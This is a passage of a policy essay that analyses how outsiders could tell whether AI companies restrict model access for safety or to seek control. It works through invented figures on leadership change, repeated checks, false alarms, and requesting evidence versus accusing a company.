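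This benefit depends on the company following the rules it has copied. Admission criteria protect nobody if they let the company admit whomever it likes, and a review date is useless if no review takes place. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* also warns that the meaning of a signal can shift over time, particularly when people have an incentive to exploit it. For example, "trusted access" may refer to a demanding check at first and later become a marketing term.

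The best features to require by law are therefore not always the best for judging motives. A law requiring every developer to publish criteria could be worth passing, even though it would remove what little evidence of motive the criteria provide. Binding review would keep more of its value as evidence if it were required by law, because its findings could still differ from company to company.

### When the person in charge changes

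A sincere founder can restrict a model for good reasons and later change, or be replaced by someone who wants power. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem, and note that the usual theory of costly signals rules it out by assuming each actor's character is fixed. Someone who passed every test in 2026 might fail them in 2030, and by then the restriction could be part of the company's routine.

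Their formal version compares the chance of a change with the stakes. A rival state will hold back from a preventive attack only if

p × V ≤ c

where *p* is the probability that a restrained state turns aggressive, *V* is what the rival would then lose, and *c* is the cost of attacking now. If the loss is 100 and an attack costs 5, the rival can tolerate a 5% chance of a change, but no more.

Outsiders who worry about a company have less drastic options than war. If the burden of an inspection is 1 on the same scale and the inspection would prevent the loss, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of that loss is above 1%. The possibility that a bad leader will replace a good one is therefore a strong reason for modest checks but a weak reason for drastic action against the current leader.

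The best response to the problem is to keep checking. Patell and Guest think continued diplomatic contact can help between states, because each exchange provides fresh evidence that a government's aims have not changed. The equivalent for companies is to reassess a restriction whenever they extend it, refuse an important applicant or finish a more capable model.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a company is seeking control today, and a 5% chance each year that a careful company becomes control-seeking. With no further evidence, the probability that the company is seeking control reaches 43% after ten years. Suppose also that an annual check catches 60% of control-seeking companies and never flags a careful one. If the company passes all ten checks, the probability is about 3.5%. If control-seeking companies learn to imitate good practice, so that the check catches only 20% of them, the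 probability after ten passes is about 19%, still less than half the figure without checks.

This works only if each check covers something new. Confirming every January that the same published criteria are still on the company's website adds almost nothing after the first year. A decision made by new management, or made when the company has more to lose, is much more informative. GPT-2 was a poor guide to later models partly because so little was at stake. Checks should become more frequent as a company's lead grows, both because more is at stake and because a company patiently seeking control could behave well until its lead became decisive.

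Checks also need consequences. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models repeated interactions between AI developers and users who can monitor them at a cost. When monitoring is cheap and unsafe behaviour is meaningfully punished, developers tend to provide safe systems and many people use them. If compliance costs developers more than they expect to lose by being caught, unsafe development spreads even when users monitor carefully at first. The model concerns safety, not bids for power, but a company that can refuse an inspector without losing anything has a similarly weak incentive to comply.

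An exit condition also helps when leadership changes, because the new chief executive has to make and justify a fresh decision instead of silently inheriting the restriction. Independent holders help even if nobody is checking, because they keep their access whoever takes over.

### How often a warning would be right

An observer could combine the seven features into a test and flag any restriction that scores badly. The number of false alarms then matters as much as the number of control-seeking companies the test catches.

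If 10 of 200 restrictions are control-seeking, a test that catches 70% of them flags 7. If the test also wrongly flags 15% of the 190 safety-led restrictions, it produces about 28 false alarms. Only one in five of the roughly 35 flagged restrictions is then control-seeking. False alarms outnumber correct flags because safety-led restrictions are much more common, even though each one is unlikely to be flagged.

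If companies learn to imitate the features and the test catches only 30% of control-seeking restrictions, the 28 false alarms remain but the correct flags drop to 3, so fewer than one flag in ten is right. The audit in the table's last row catches 90% of the control-seeking restrictions it examines and wrongly flags 10% of the others.

| Version of the test | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Control-seeking among the rest |
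|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7 | 28.5 | 20% | 1.8% |
| After imitation | 3 | 28.5 | 10% | 4.2% |
| Catches every control-seeker | 10 | 28.5 | 26% | 0% |
| Wrongly flags only 5% | 7 | 9.5 | 42% | 1.6% |
| Original, then an audit of each flagged case | 6.3 | 2.9 | 69% | 1.9% |

Reducing false alarms would improve a flag's reliability much more than catching every control-seeker would. The designer of such a test should therefore spend more effort accounting for innocent reasons for a bad score, such as haste, secrecy laws and a shortage of computing capacity, than adding warning signs.

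Imitation also makes passing the test less reassuring. Overall, 5% of the restrictions are control-seeking. Among those that pass the original test, the share is 1.8%. After imitation it is 4.2%, so passing barely lowers the chance that a restriction is control-seeking.

These results depend on how many of the 200 restrictions were control-seeking, which nobody knows. If 40 were, the original test would produce 28 correct flags and 24 false alarms, so more than half of its flags would be right. Much of the disagreement between people who trust AI companies and people who don't may come from different assumptions about this number, even when they agree about every fact in the comparison table.

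### The costs of the two mistakes

A false accusation can harm more than one company's reputation. If the public punishes a developer for restricting a dangerous model, other developers learn that general release is safer for them. An accuser who is wrong four times out of five also loses credibility, and few people will listen to the one accusation that is correct.

Missing a real bid for control could be much worse for everybody, and harder to reverse. By the time outsiders were sure a company was making one, they might no longer be able to stop it.

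Whether to act on a flag therefore depends on what the action would do in each case. The next figures, also invented, compare two responses on a single scale of harm and benefit.

| Response | Harm if the restriction is safety-led | Benefit if it is control-seeking | Worthwhile when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request evidence or confidential access | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Accuse and penalise the company | 30 | 40 | 43% |

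Each threshold is the probability at which the expected harm equals the expected benefit. For the accusation, that is 30 ÷ (30 + 40), or 43%. A flag that is right one time in five is well above the threshold for a request and well below the one for an accusation. A flag still justifies a request even after imitation has halved its reliability.

Someone could object that 40 is far too low, given how terrible a successful bid for control would be. With a benefit of 1,000, an accusation would be worthwhile at a probability of only 3%, so an observer should accuse every company that restricted anything. But the number for the harm from a false accusation should also be much larger, because penalties could frighten careful developers into releasing models that could help people build biological weapons. An accusation also may not stop a determined control-seeker, and it could prompt the company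 to hide more.

Automatic penalties would make the problem of false alarms worse. Patell and Guest consider a system in which evidence that a country had broken its commitments would automatically disable some of its AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure. They warn that such a system could produce "disastrous false positives" if there were no way to interrupt it, but that an interruption might also let a powerful offender escape. A rule that punished a company as soon as it missed a review date would have both weaknesses on a smaller scale.

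### Requesting evidence

A request is useful if the response would differ between the two explanations. The company would say it takes safety seriously under either one, so an observer could instead ask for the date of the next review, a sample of rejected applications, or an auditor's finding on whether any one person can use the unrestricted model without leaving a record.

CSET warns that openness can conflict with privacy and security, so a careful company may have good reason not to answer in public. It has less reason to refuse a confidential reviewer with security clearance. Suppose that 20% of the careful companies on the original list of flagged cases would refuse such a reviewer, compared with 70% of the control-seeking ones. A refusal would then raise the probability that a company is control-seeking from 20% to 46%. That is only just above the invented threshold for an accusation,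 so an observer would do better to ask a regulator to compel an answer.

If imitation makes flags very weak, it may be better to review every company than only the flagged ones. After imitation, 10% of flagged restrictions are control-seeking, compared with 4% of the others, so a reviewer who visited only the flagged companies would miss 7 of the 10 control-seekers. Giving reviewers routine access to every developer of a frontier model would avoid that, and no company would have to treat a visit as an insult. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement of September 2026, advocated steps across the industry similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. Such evaluators would help determine a company's motive only if they could examine its access decisions and internal use of its models, as well as the models' dangers.

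A careful company can also gain from a request. If the audit in the earlier example finds nothing wrong with a flagged company, the probability that it is seeking control falls from 20% to under 3%, a larger drop than any announcement of its own could produce.
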